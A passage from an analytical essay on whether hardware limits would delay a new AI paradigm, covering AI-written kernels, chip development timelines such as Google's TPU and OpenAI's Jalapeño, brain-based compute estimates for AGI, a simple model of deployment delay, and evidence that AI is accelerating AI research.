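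Agents can also do worse on unfamiliar chips. Zang and colleagues tested agents on the 110 PyTorch operations across six types of chip. One specialised agent succeeded on 87% of the operations on an Nvidia GPU but only 25% on a chip from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 succeeded on 83% to 96% on every chip, but on one chip its kernels ran at less than a fifth of the speed of the existing ones. It also used up to twice as many tokens on the other chips as on the Nvidia one. A new chip for an unusual method would therefore still need a lot of human work on its software, at least if speed mattered.

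For a researcher with an ordinary GPU, getting a new kernel written now costs very little. The KernelGenBench study used about 15 billion tokens and cost about $20,000. At that average price per token, a working kernel cost roughly $2 to $8, depending on the agent, compared with weeks of an expert's time. Even if a difficult operation cost a hundred times as much, a small laboratory could pay for it. An idea that runs ten times too slowly only because it lacks a kernel is therefore much less likely to go unnoticed than when Barham and Isard wrote.

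The evidence is weaker for training, which a new idea needs first. FastKernels tests only inference, and KernelBench times only the forward calculation, while the compiler Nair and Jiang used failed on the backward calculation. An agent that has to reproduce a function also can't make the kind of change that sped up some of the methods in earlier sections. ParaRNN restricted its recurrent weights and TNT reset its local memory at regular intervals, and both changes altered what the network computes. A test that compares outputs with the original would reject such a method, so someone has to judge whether it keeps what made the original worth running.

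## How long it takes to build chips for a new idea

Some methods would run badly on today's accelerators however good the software, so they would need a different chip. The last premise of the hardware objection is that suitable chips would take years to arrive in quantity. Recent projects suggest that a rich company can go from a first design to working servers in about two years, but that making enough chips to matter takes closer to three.

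### The stages of a new chip

Dean and Vahdat (2023), in *Exciting Directions for ML Models and the Implications for Computing Hardware*, gave Google's view of how long a chip takes under the best industry practice:

1. Architecture, 6 to 12 months. Engineers choose the chip's circuits and memory and estimate how fast it would run the intended programs.
2. Implementation, 12 months. They describe every circuit in detail, check the description for errors, and decide where each part goes.
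3. Tape-out, 6 months. They hand the finished design to a manufacturer, which makes the first chips.
4. Production, 12 months. They test those chips, correct faults, build servers around them and prepare for volume manufacturing.

These stages add up to 36 to 42 months, somewhat longer than Hooker's 2020 estimate of two to three years. Hooker also put the cost at $30 million to $80 million and thought a chip was worth building only if it would be needed for more than three years. Checking takes up much of the second stage because nobody can patch a circuit after manufacture. A serious mistake means making the chip again, which adds months.

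### Google's first TPU

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google designed, checked, built and deployed its first TPU in 15 months. The team saved time by limiting what the chip had to do. The TPU plugged into existing servers, which sent it every instruction, so control circuits took up only 2% of the chip. It could run trained models but couldn't train new ones, and Google bought GPUs for training.

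The designers also left out support for skipping zeros because it would have delayed deployment. Dense multiplication got its own circuits first partly because they were quicker to build. Dean and Vahdat list special hardware for scattered data among the features of later TPUs.

The TPU was somewhat slower than it could have been because it was designed in a hurry. Slow memory limited the speed of four of the six programs that Jouppi and colleagues tested. The TPU was still 15 to 30 times as fast on average as the CPUs and GPUs in the same data centres, although it was made with an older manufacturing process than the CPUs. A chip that suits its task this much better than the alternatives can be worth having even if its designers make compromises to finish it sooner.

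Google took 15 months to build the chip, after about seven years without a good enough reason to start. It had discussed special chips for its data centres as early as 2006, but the few programs that would have benefited could run on spare computers at almost no cost. In 2013 a forecast showed that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres to handle the speech recognition. The company then made the chip a priority.

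Designers can sometimes fit a new idea into a chip they have already started. Google began designing its second TPU, which could train models as well as run them, in 2014. A year later, researchers introduced batch normalization, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network and can make training many times faster. It needed more general-purpose arithmetic than the engineers had planned for, so they enlarged that part of the chip and added a circuit for inverse square roots. Google still deployed the chip in 2017. If an idea needs only a new unit beside the matrix circuits, designers could add that unit to the next generation of an existing product.

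### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, is a recent and far more complex design. OpenAI (2026) announced that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with help from the chip company Broadcom and from OpenAI's own models. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to the tape-out in November 2025. The table compares the project with Google's typical figures.

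| Stage | Dean and Vahdat | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and implementation | 18–24 months | 9 months |
| Tape-out to first chips | 6 months | about 6 months |
| First chips to first use | 12 months | about 7 months |
| First chips to most of the output | not given | about 19 months |

The last two figures for Jalapeño are based on planned dates. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) puts the first deployment at the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the production towards the end of 2027. If these dates hold, the chips will first be used about 22 months after design began, and most will be produced about 34 months after it began. Counting from the first hiring adds about seven months to each figure.

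Jalapeño was early, and it also seems to perform well. OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as on Nvidia's previous generation. Shan and colleagues consider Rubin the fairer comparison, and Jalapeño produced about as much text per dollar as Rubin did, although it hadn't yet used a common technique for speeding up text generation. The software also took less time to write than it used to. OpenAI used AI to write much of the code, and within two months it had three freely downloadable models that weren't in its original plan running at high performance.

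Shan and colleagues say that Meta's and Microsoft's chip programmes started much earlier than Jalapeño's but have made little progress, so money alone doesn't guarantee a chip in two years. Jalapeño was also easier to design than a chip for a missing ingredient would be, because its designers knew exactly which calculations it had to do. A new method's calculations might change while engineers were still designing the chip.

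### Why volume takes longer

A laboratory needs many thousands of chips, and few factories can make the most advanced ones. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) counts 25 manufacturers with leading-edge factories in 2002–2003 and four by 2014–2016. One of those four then gave up on the next generation.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. Advanced packaging joins these stacks to the processor through very fine connections. Each of OpenAI's Jalapeño chips has 216 GB of this memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Jalapeño uses the same generation of memory and of TSMC's manufacturing process as Nvidia's Rubin. Anyone who wanted a similar chip for a new method would compete with OpenAI and Nvidia for the same supplies.

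Memory and advanced packaging are in short supply. The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks both because they limit how much electricity data centres will use. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least until the end of 2027. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory and advanced packaging as bottlenecks alongside gas turbines and grid connections. Its November 2026 outlook still includes both, together with power equipment and delays in connecting to the grid. In an article on that outlook, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, Morales (2026) calls power grids the real bottleneck, ahead of AI chips.

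A shortage of power would probably help a new chip more than hurt it. Shan and colleagues write that OpenAI designed Jalapeño for work per watt because data-centre power limits the company more than budget or floor space does. If a new method ran 20 times more efficiently on a chip built for it, a laboratory short of power could replace its old accelerators with the new chips and do 20 times as much work with the same grid connection.

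Shortages of memory and packaging are a more direct obstacle. They would most affect methods that read a lot of data and use each number only once, such as a model with separate weights for every user. A chip for logical search might avoid them. For example, the REASON design for symbolic work is tiny and uses an older manufacturing process, for which there may be less competition.

A laboratory that buys many accelerators could also ask its suppliers to make the new chip in place of some of them. This would take at least a few months, because the factory needs new masks (which carry the patterns it prints onto silicon) and has to finish the chips already in progress. The laboratory would also need to be confident in the method, because it would give up accelerators it knows how to use. If its suppliers doubled its total computing every year, a laboratory that switched all its orders could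 have half its computing on the new chip a year after deliveries began.

### Chips that already exist for other kinds of computation

An idea that suits GPUs badly might suit a chip that someone has already designed, in which case the first stages would be unnecessary.

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brief signals that brain cells send. Intel's Hala Point, a 2024 research machine, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and can simulate 1.15 billion neurons on at most 2,600 watts. In 2025 researchers from Intel and two universities adapted a recurrent language model with 370 million parameters to Loihi 2. They reported that it ran up to three times as fast as a transformer on a small Nvidia GPU for portable devices and used half the energy. SpiNNaker 2 puts about 150 small processor cores on each chip, and its designers planned a machine with about five million cores. In 2023 researchers ran a language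 model on a SpiNNaker 2 chip, and it did about as well as an LSTM, a design from 1997.

These results show that the chips can run language models, but at a scale at least a thousand times smaller than that of the leading models. They also show that a chip can exist for years without anyone finding a method that makes it worth buying in bulk.

Wafer-scale chips have progressed much further. Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips, but Cerebras keeps it whole. The third version of its chip, from 2024, has 900,000 cores and 44 GB of memory spread among them, so data rarely has to travel far. That should help recurrent methods and others that reuse little data, provided everything fits in that memory. In May 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured more than 2,500 tokens per second for a single user of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, compared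 with about 1,000 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. This is the strongest result for any of the alternatives, but Cerebras got it with an ordinary transformer, since companies with unusual chips have to earn money from existing models.

Reconfigurable chips, usually called FPGAs, consist of simple circuits whose connections engineers can change in hours. In 2017 Microsoft used one to run a large GRU, a recurrent network, at 39.5 trillion operations per second without grouping requests into batches. That was fast for a recurrent network at the time, but Rubin's matrix units can do a hundred times as many operations per second. The connections that make an FPGA flexible also take up space and slow it down, so FPGAs are more useful for testing an idea than for training a leading model, although testing is the stage that recognition delay slows.

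Physics-based chips are the least developed. An ordinary chip is designed so that its components behave like ideal switches, which always give the same output for the same input regardless of earlier inputs, send signals in one direction and operate in step with a clock. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (Aifer, Belateche and colleagues, 2025) proposes dropping some of these requirements and using the circuit's natural behaviour to calculate. For example, a p-bit is a circuit that flips at random between 0 and 1, so a network of p-bits can produce random samples directly instead of calculating them. Multiplying two numbers takes tens to hundreds of transistors on an ordinary chip but might take only a handful of components on a physics-based one.

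Several of the paper's co-authors work for Normal Computing, a company that develops such chips. An early prototype from the company had eight coupled circuits on a board and could invert an 8 by 8 matrix, a far smaller task than running a language model. Aifer and colleagues accept that scaling these devices up will take much more work. They also point out that Amdahl's law limits the gain, because such a circuit can speed up only part of a typical program. Someone also has to invent algorithms that suit the circuits.

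### Chips for one kind of model

Some companies are instead making chips more specialized. In 2024, Etched announced a chip that runs only transformers and said that eight of them could generate more than 500,000 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In February 2026, Taalas announced a chip with one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, permanently built into its circuits. The company reported about 17,000 tokens per second for each user and said that it could make a chip for a different model in two months. These are the companies' own figures, but large gains are plausible because a chip with fixed weights doesn't have to fetch them from memory.

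A chip with a model built into it can't run a new paradigm, and its model can't even learn a new fact. If such chips used a large share of manufacturing capacity, less would be left for everything else, and companies that owned them would have a reason to keep using the built-in models.

A chip that a company makes for transformers can still run other things, though perhaps not fast. OpenAI designed Jalapeño from scratch for LLMs, but Shan and colleagues call it a general chip for running AI models. It has general-purpose units as well as a systolic array, and it handles small matrices better than chips with larger arrays do. OpenAI's engineers used code written by AI to run the video game Doom and a simulation of flowing liquid on it.

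Training is a bigger gap. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that the chip isn't designed to train new models, for which OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others. Its fastest arithmetic uses 4-bit numbers, which may be too imprecise for training, according to Tom's Hardware. A new paradigm would have to be trained before anyone could use it, and such chips would help little at that stage. They would be especially unsuited to continual learning, because a model that learned during use would need training arithmetic all the time.

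### Who pays for unusual chips

Thompson and Spanuth give an economic reason to expect less hardware for unusual ideas. For decades, everyone who bought a computer helped pay for better CPUs, which attracted more buyers. As CPUs improved more slowly, large users such as AI companies had more reason to move to specialized chips. That takes money away from CPUs, which then improve even more slowly. Work that can't move stays on CPUs, in what Thompson and Spanuth call a "slow lane".

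They also estimated how many special chips someone would have to make before it became cheaper than buying CPUs and upgrading them. The answer depends on how much faster the special chip is and how quickly CPUs are improving:

| Advantage of the special chip | CPUs improve 48% a year | CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times faster | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
| 2 times faster | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

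The right-hand column describes CPUs around 2010 and shows why so many companies then began to specialise. Today a chip for a new AI idea has to compete with accelerators rather than CPUs. Between the V100 of 2017 and Rubin, the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's matrix units grew by about 47% a year. Its general-purpose units, which a method poorly suited to the matrix units would have to use, sped up by about 26% a year. Prices have also risen, so performance per dollar has grown more slowly. Still, for an idea that can use the matrix units at all, the left-hand column may now be the better description. If a chip with a twofold advantage took three years to reach the market, ordinary accelerators might have overtaken it by then.

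A leading laboratory could meet these thresholds, but a university could not. OpenAI and Broadcom plan to install Jalapeño at gigawatt scale. If half of one gigawatt went to the chips, at 700 watts each, it would power about 700,000 of them. Thompson and Spanuth's design costs date from 2018 and reached about $80 million for the most advanced chips. Even if a design now cost $1 billion, that would add only about $1,400 to the cost of each of 700,000 chips. Cost is therefore a weak reason to expect delay once a large laboratory wants the chip. It matters more earlier, when the idea has only a few academic supporters. Thompson and Spanuth list small markets and fast-changing calculations among the cases that miss out on specialized chips.

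AI revenue now pays for many chip designs at once. Axios lists chips from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and reports that Anthropic is looking into building its own and that OpenAI has a second generation well under way and a third taking shape. As more teams learn to make chips, more of them could respond to a new idea. AI agents have also increased demand for CPUs.

But most of this money goes into different ways of doing the same work. Jalapeño's matrix engine is a systolic array like the TPU's, and its designers built it for language models, as their competitors did with their chips. Ten such chips give researchers plenty of choice for running language models but hardly any for running logic programs. The variety would help an unusual method only after a company had decided to build a chip for it, because the company could then hire from a much larger pool of engineers than Google could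 in 2013.

### How far AI has shortened the work

AI has helped design chips for several years, mostly in the implementation stage. Dean and Vahdat described a program that arranged the parts of a TPU block in 24 hours, compared with six to eight person-weeks for human experts. Its layout needed 2.9% less wiring. On a full TPU, the program did better than the experts on 26 of 37 blocks and worse on four.

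By 2026 AI was involved in more of the process. OpenAI says its models helped explore designs, measure and check them faster, and improve the arithmetic circuits. According to Shan and colleagues, AI made the matrix engine 10% smaller and the general-purpose vector units 8% smaller. All About Circuits quotes Greg Brockman as saying the amount of time the models saved "was very surprising to us".

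Nobody has published an estimate of how long Jalapeño would have taken without AI, and Broadcom's experience must account for some of the speed. Google took only 15 months to get its first TPU, a much simpler chip, into use without help from AI. Still, Jalapeño is a complex chip, and it went from design to tape-out in nine months, about half the shortest time that Dean and Vahdat considered normal in 2023.

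The later stages limit how much more time AI can save. Even if AI cut the time for architecture and implementation to zero, Dean and Vahdat's other two stages would still take 18 months. Jalapeño has followed this pattern, with nine months of design and first use planned 13 months later. AI can speed up the testing of finished chips, but a factory still has to build each chip layer by layer, and better design software doesn't give it more machines or memory.

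Quick designs could also help before anyone makes a chip. Dean and Vahdat suggest running automatically generated designs on emulators, machines that imitate a chip at a much lower speed. OpenAI already has a simulator that predicts Jalapeño's performance to within 5%. If AI could produce a credible design in weeks, the inventor of a method that runs slowly on GPUs could show a laboratory how fast it would run on suitable hardware. But emulators are far too slow to train a large model, so the inventor would still need small experiments to show that the method was worth building a chip for.

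## How large a slowdown would have to be to cause years of delay

Instead of waiting two or three years for a suitable chip, a laboratory could run a new method on its existing accelerators, even if they were badly suited to it. That might work even with a huge slowdown if the method needed little computing to begin with. Nobody knows how much computing AGI needs, but several people have estimated it from the human brain.

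### Estimates based on the brain

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AGI at human speed. The AGI had to be able to invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. But his estimate was for three years after people widely knew how to build an AGI, when programmers would have had time to make it efficient.

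The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between brain cells), and Byrnes estimates that a signal crosses each one 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, for a total of at most 10¹⁴ crossings a second. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on the brain's computing power was Byrnes's starting point, allowed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each crossing. Byrnes thinks 1 is enough, which gives at most 10¹⁴ operations a second, slightly more than the 8.3 × 10¹³ that an RTX 4090 graphics card can do.

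Byrnes based his memory estimate on GPT-3, an LLM from 2020. He guessed that it could fit into 100 GB and held 100 times as much LLM-type knowledge as any person, so one person's share would take 1 GB. If a tenth of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) stores knowledge of that type, the whole cortex stores about 10 GB. The graphics card reads 1,000 GB a second, so it could go through everything the AGI knew 100 times a second.

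A commenter on the post replied that the card reaches 10¹⁴ operations a second only in dense matrix multiplication, whereas the brain's operations are very sparse. To run the brain's network as dense matrices, a program would have to fill in the missing connections with zeros, which would multiply the number of synapses by at least ten. It would also have to process every synapse 100 times a second, although a signal crosses most of them once a second or less. These two changes raise the total from 10¹⁴ operations a second to 10¹⁷.

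A program that skipped the zeros would be limited by memory bandwidth instead. The commenter estimated that each operation would need about one byte from memory, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second in total, which would take 100 RTX 4090s. That might be too few cards to hold the network, which would occupy 100,000 GB at one byte per synapse, because 100 cards with 24 GB each hold only 2,400 GB. Holding it would take about 4,200 of these cards or 350 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs.

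Batching many copies of the AGI would ease the bandwidth limit only if the copies shared the same weights. Byrnes thinks a real AGI must keep changing its weights as it learns, so its copies might end up with different weights.

The table compares these figures with two others from the post and its comments, and converts them all into H100s at their peak 16-bit speed.

| Estimate | Operations per second | H100s |
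|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 |
| An engineer who works on AI chips | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 70 |
| The commenter who counted the zeros | 10¹⁷ | 100 |
| Median forecast on the site Metaculus | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 300 |

The engineer thought memory would be the tighter limit and would require 960 A100s, costing perhaps $50 million in total, which AI companies could easily afford. The Metaculus forecast was for a less demanding kind of AGI, five years after its first demonstration.

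All of these amounts are small for a data centre. By January 2026, the world's AI chips together had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). So even if the commenter is right about a thousandfold slowdown, a large company could still run such an AGI on its existing chips.

### Whether a program has to copy brain cells

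Byrnes answered that software doesn't have to copy the brain neuron by neuron. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly orders of magnitude faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. He later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly on a 3-gigahertz PC, though less exact imitations had run the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

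In the cortex, about 100 neurons form a tightly connected group called a minicolumn. If each minicolumn does one job, a program could do that job in a few steps without simulating all 100 neurons. Similarly, if the brain represents an item by switching on a random, sparse set of neurons, a program could give the item a serial number. Byrnes guesses that such shortcuts could reduce the computation needed by a factor of 100, but he says he offers no justification for the number. It would be hard to justify because nobody knows what a minicolumn computes.

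GPT-3 provides some evidence about how much efficiency a dense program loses. Byrnes compared one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3 with 0.3 seconds of work by the language areas of the cortex. He put GPT-3 at 3 × 10¹¹ operations and the cortex at 3 × 10¹². The commenter put GPT-3 at 8 × 10¹¹ and thought the two were equal within the uncertainty. Both agree that a dense network can do language work roughly comparable to the cortex's without needing a thousand times as many operations.

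The commenter added that the brain learns language from perhaps 100 times less data, and attributed this to its larger, sparser network. If the missing ability is learning from little data, GPT-3 doesn't show that a dense program can have it. Byrnes thinks better learning algorithms explain most of the difference.

In June 2024 Byrnes corrected two parts of his argument about memory. A reader had pointed out that Kim Peek reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word, and the text alone would take up several gigabytes. Byrnes raised his limit from 10 GB to 100 GB. He also accepted that he had confused the information a brain uses with the capacity it needs for learning, since a learner may have to keep track of a great many ideas that turn out to be wrong.

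He kept his 75% estimate, saying that he had already allowed for errors of this size. But 100 GB wouldn't fit in an RTX 4090's own memory, so the claim about a single card now looks weaker. Needing 100 GB makes little difference to a laboratory, because one Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory.

### Training and repeated experiments

A laboratory has to train an AGI before anyone can run it, and will probably make many failed attempts first. Byrnes notes that raising a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. The table gives the cost of training an AGI if it also needed 20 years of experience, at the two rates in dispute, using H100s that cost $3 an hour and run at 40% of their peak speed.

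| | 10¹⁴ operations per second | 10¹⁷ operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in one training run | 6 × 10²² | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Share of the largest known run | 0.01% | 13% |
| Cost of one run | $130,000 | $130 million |
| Cost of 100 runs | $13 million | $13 billion |

The largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. A leading laboratory could therefore pay for one run even with the thousandfold slowdown. A hundred runs would be a major commitment. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, a hundred runs would use about a third of a year's spending.

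The slowdown would matter more to everyone else. A university group might be able to pay $130,000 for an experiment, but not $130 million. Byrnes thinks a start-up or university could well discover the key algorithm, because people run far more experiments on small computers than on huge ones. A thousandfold slowdown would make such a discovery much less likely.

Time could also be a problem. To fit 20 years of experience into three months, the system must run at 80 times human speed. If it updates its state 100 times per second of experience, it has 125 microseconds for each update, and thousands of chips may have to exchange results within that time. Adding more chips wouldn't necessarily help, for the same reason it doesn't help an ordinary recurrent network. If the method allowed it, training many copies on different experiences and combining what they learn would avoid this problem.

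An AGI might also need far more than 20 years of experience. Byrnes cites Holden Karnofsky's estimate that, for AI systems like today's, training could take several hundred million times as much computing as a year of use. At a ratio of 300 million, even an AGI that ran at 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 10³⁰ operations to train, roughly 2,000 times as many as the largest known training run.

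### A simple model of the wait

The following model is only illustrative, but it shows how the slowdown and the size of the method combine. Let

- s be the slowdown factor,
- m be the computing a laboratory can afford for the method today, divided by what the method would need on suitable hardware,
- g be the factor by which affordable computing grows each year.

After t years, the laboratory can afford m × gᵗ times what the method would need on suitable hardware. On accelerators it has to afford s times that amount, so the wait is

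t = ln(s/m) / ln(g)

or zero if s is no larger than m. Take m = 10 and g = 4. A slowdown of 10 causes no wait, a slowdown of 100 causes a wait of 1.7 years, and a slowdown of 1,000 causes one of 3.3 years. Because growth compounds, making the slowdown ten times worse adds only 1.7 years.

If m is below 1, the laboratory can't afford the method even on ideal chips. For example, if training takes 2,000 times as much computing as the largest known run and g = 5, the laboratory would wait 4.7 years with any hardware, and a thousandfold slowdown would add another 4.3. A slowdown therefore adds the most delay to methods that already cost as much as laboratories can afford, or more.

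Waiting is only one option. Researchers could rewrite the method to suit accelerators, or engineers could build new chips. If a laboratory pursues all three, then

deployment delay = the shortest of (waiting, rewriting, building chips)

A rich company needs about two years to put a new chip into use and close to three to make it in quantity, so deployment would be delayed much longer than three years only if all three options were slow.

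### Growth rates in 2026

The computing used for the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, with an uncertainty range of roughly fourfold to sixfold. Part of that growth comes from longer runs. Epoch AI found that their length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and expects it to reach a sensible maximum of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in computing would fall to about 3.6-fold a year unless laboratories added chips faster to compensate.

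The supply of chips is growing more slowly still. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The top laboratories have outpaced the market by taking a growing share of it. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI points out that their growth could slow towards the market's rate once their share is large, and that AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

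The table shows the slowdown needed to cause a given wait at each of these rates. It assumes m = 10, meaning the method would need, on suitable hardware, a tenth of the computing the laboratory can afford.

| Yearly growth | 1-year wait | 3-year wait | 5-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (largest training runs since 2020) | 50 | 1,250 | 31,000 |
| 3.6-fold (the same without longer runs) | 36 | 460 | 5,800 |
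| 2.5-fold (new chips worldwide) | 25 | 160 | 980 |

If a method would need all the compute the laboratory can afford even on suitable hardware, the slowdowns in the table become ten times smaller. At the slowest growth rate, a 16-fold slowdown would then cause a three-year wait. If a laboratory can afford a run as large as the largest known one, m is about 8,000 for the 20-year training run at Byrnes's rate, so even the thousandfold slowdown would cause no wait.

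Few of the methods in earlier sections have slowdowns large enough to cause a three-year wait with m = 10. The simulated REASON chip was 1.6 times as fast as an A100 at symbolic work and 12 times as fast as a desktop GPU. Fast feedforward networks got about 1% of their theoretical gain on a GPU, so a chip that delivered the full gain would be about 110 times as fast. That slowdown would cause a wait of 1.5 years at fivefold growth, or 2.6 years at 2.5-fold growth.

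These slowdowns measure chip time, but a laboratory may run short of electricity first. REASON's energy advantage over the A100 was 268-fold. A laboratory with plenty of chips but too little electricity would have to estimate its slowdown from this larger number, at least for the symbolic part of its work.

It is also unclear whether computing will keep growing at its recent pace through 2030, according to Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, investment in computing drives progress in algorithms because researchers use the computing for experiments. If that is right, slower growth would make a laboratory wait longer and slow any attempt to rewrite the method.

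### Whether laboratories would divert their chips

The model treats everything a laboratory can afford as available for the new method, but chips that run an unproven method can't improve or serve an existing one. If the laboratory will spend only a fraction f of that amount on the new method, the wait grows by up to

ln(1/f) / ln(g)

years. With fivefold growth, a laboratory that commits a tenth adds 1.4 years, and one that commits a hundredth adds 2.9. Reluctance of this kind can therefore cost as much time as a tenfold or hundredfold slowdown.

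Laboratories have good reason to be reluctant to move chips while existing methods are still improving quickly. Alexander's case for quick adoption assumes that this improvement has stopped, in which case leaving chips where they are would be less valuable and f would rise. But a plateau could be gradual and hard to recognise. A laboratory whose models improved a little less each year might keep most of its chips on them for several years before concluding that it needed something else.

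If laboratories did change their minds, they could find a lot of computing quickly. At the prices used above, Anthropic's current yearly spending would buy about 38 times as much computing as the largest known training run used. Spending all of it on one run would mean giving up other research and serving no customers, but even a quarter would pay for a run nine times as large as the largest known so far. Laboratories could also try to rent chips from other companies, since the leading laboratories use less than half of the world's AI computing.

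Only one laboratory has to be willing to deploy a method, so the laboratory most willing to take risks matters more than the average one. A start-up with no existing product has nothing to protect, but it also has far fewer chips. If a laboratory with 1% of a leader's computing power committed all of it to the method, it would be using the same amount as a leader that committed 1%.

A company won't design a chip for a method it doesn't believe in, so the two or three years of chip development begin only once it is convinced. If the method runs slowly on existing chips, a convincing trial costs more, which makes the decision harder.

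### Researchers and users with fixed budgets

Recognition delay adds to the deployment delay, and the growth rates above don't apply to it in the same way. Computing at the leading laboratories has grown so fast mainly because they spend more every year. A researcher with a fixed budget benefits only from better chips, so g is at most 1.47, the factor by which the matrix speed of Nvidia's GPUs grows each year.

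At that rate, a tenfold slowdown delays this researcher by six years. It would delay a laboratory whose computing power grew fivefold a year by only 1.4 years. If the method depends on a GPU's general-purpose units, which improved by about 26% a year, the researcher's delay is ten years. So a slowdown too small to delay deployment much could still stop an outsider from showing that an idea works.

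Six to ten years is a pessimistic estimate, however, because the researcher can test a smaller version, win a larger grant, or interest a company in the idea. AI can also now write many of the kernels that outsiders once had to do without.

Customers would face a similar problem once an AGI existed. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, one copy would need about 100 H100s running at full speed and cost $300 an hour, more than most workers earn. At Byrnes's rate, it would cost about 30 cents an hour. Electricity would be a small part of either figure. Byrnes calculates that even a chip using 1,000 times as much energy as the brain would need only about $2 of electricity an hour.

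If chips were the only thing improving, the price would take at least six years to fall from $300 an hour to $30. AGI would count as having arrived even at the higher price, and it might be well worth the money for scientific research or for redesigning its own software. But most people and businesses would have to wait for a cheaper version.

### How AI could speed up the rewriting

AI could shorten rewriting more than the other options. The best evidence on how much AI speeds up research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR. After studying Anthropic from the inside for eleven weeks, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident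 that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR separated the effect of AI from other causes.

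Individual researchers must have sped up by more than the models did. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She reasons that:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more training computing. If total progress doubled and computing grew no faster than before, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast.
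2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only the work speeds up, progress rises with the square root of that speed-up. The work must therefore be going four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more work. This raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. *My picture of the present in AI* gave much lower estimates earlier, of 1.6-fold for engineering and 1.15- to 1.2-fold for overall progress.

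Suppose that rewriting a method for accelerators would have taken two years without AI. If all the work were writing and checking code, a tenfold speed-up from AI would cut this to about ten weeks. If experiments mattered as much as labour, the square-root rule would give a speed-up of 3.2, and the work would take about seven and a half months. In either case, rewriting the method would take less time than building a chip or waiting out most of the slowdowns in the table.

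A method that runs slowly also takes longer to rewrite, because each test of the original takes longer. If experiments needed 100 times as much computing and the laboratory didn't provide more, the square-root rule would turn the two years into more than six, even with AI's help. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since researchers could run many tests on small versions, and each improvement would reduce the computing needed for the next test. Still, a laboratory might need to commit a lot of computing to a method before an efficient version existed.

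METR's assessment also doesn't show how well AI would handle an unfamiliar method, because it measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's researchers were improving a kind of model they already understood. Bot Mutiny reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers saw signs that it soon might. Finding a parallel form of a serial method, or a dense form of a sparse one, may be more like that work than like ordinary programming.

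The acceleration could continue, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, less than a year away. If AGI needs a missing ingredient, such an extrapolation could fail before AI gets that far. But AI would still be a much better research tool than any available when a lack of GPUs was holding back neural networks, and it could help find the ingredient as well as rewrite it.

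Faster research helps much less with the other two options. A factory still needs months to make a chip, and a laboratory's computing still grows only as fast as it can buy or rent chips. Rapid progress with existing models also gives laboratories another reason to keep using their chips for those models, so AI could make rewriting a new method much faster but also make laboratories slower to start the work.
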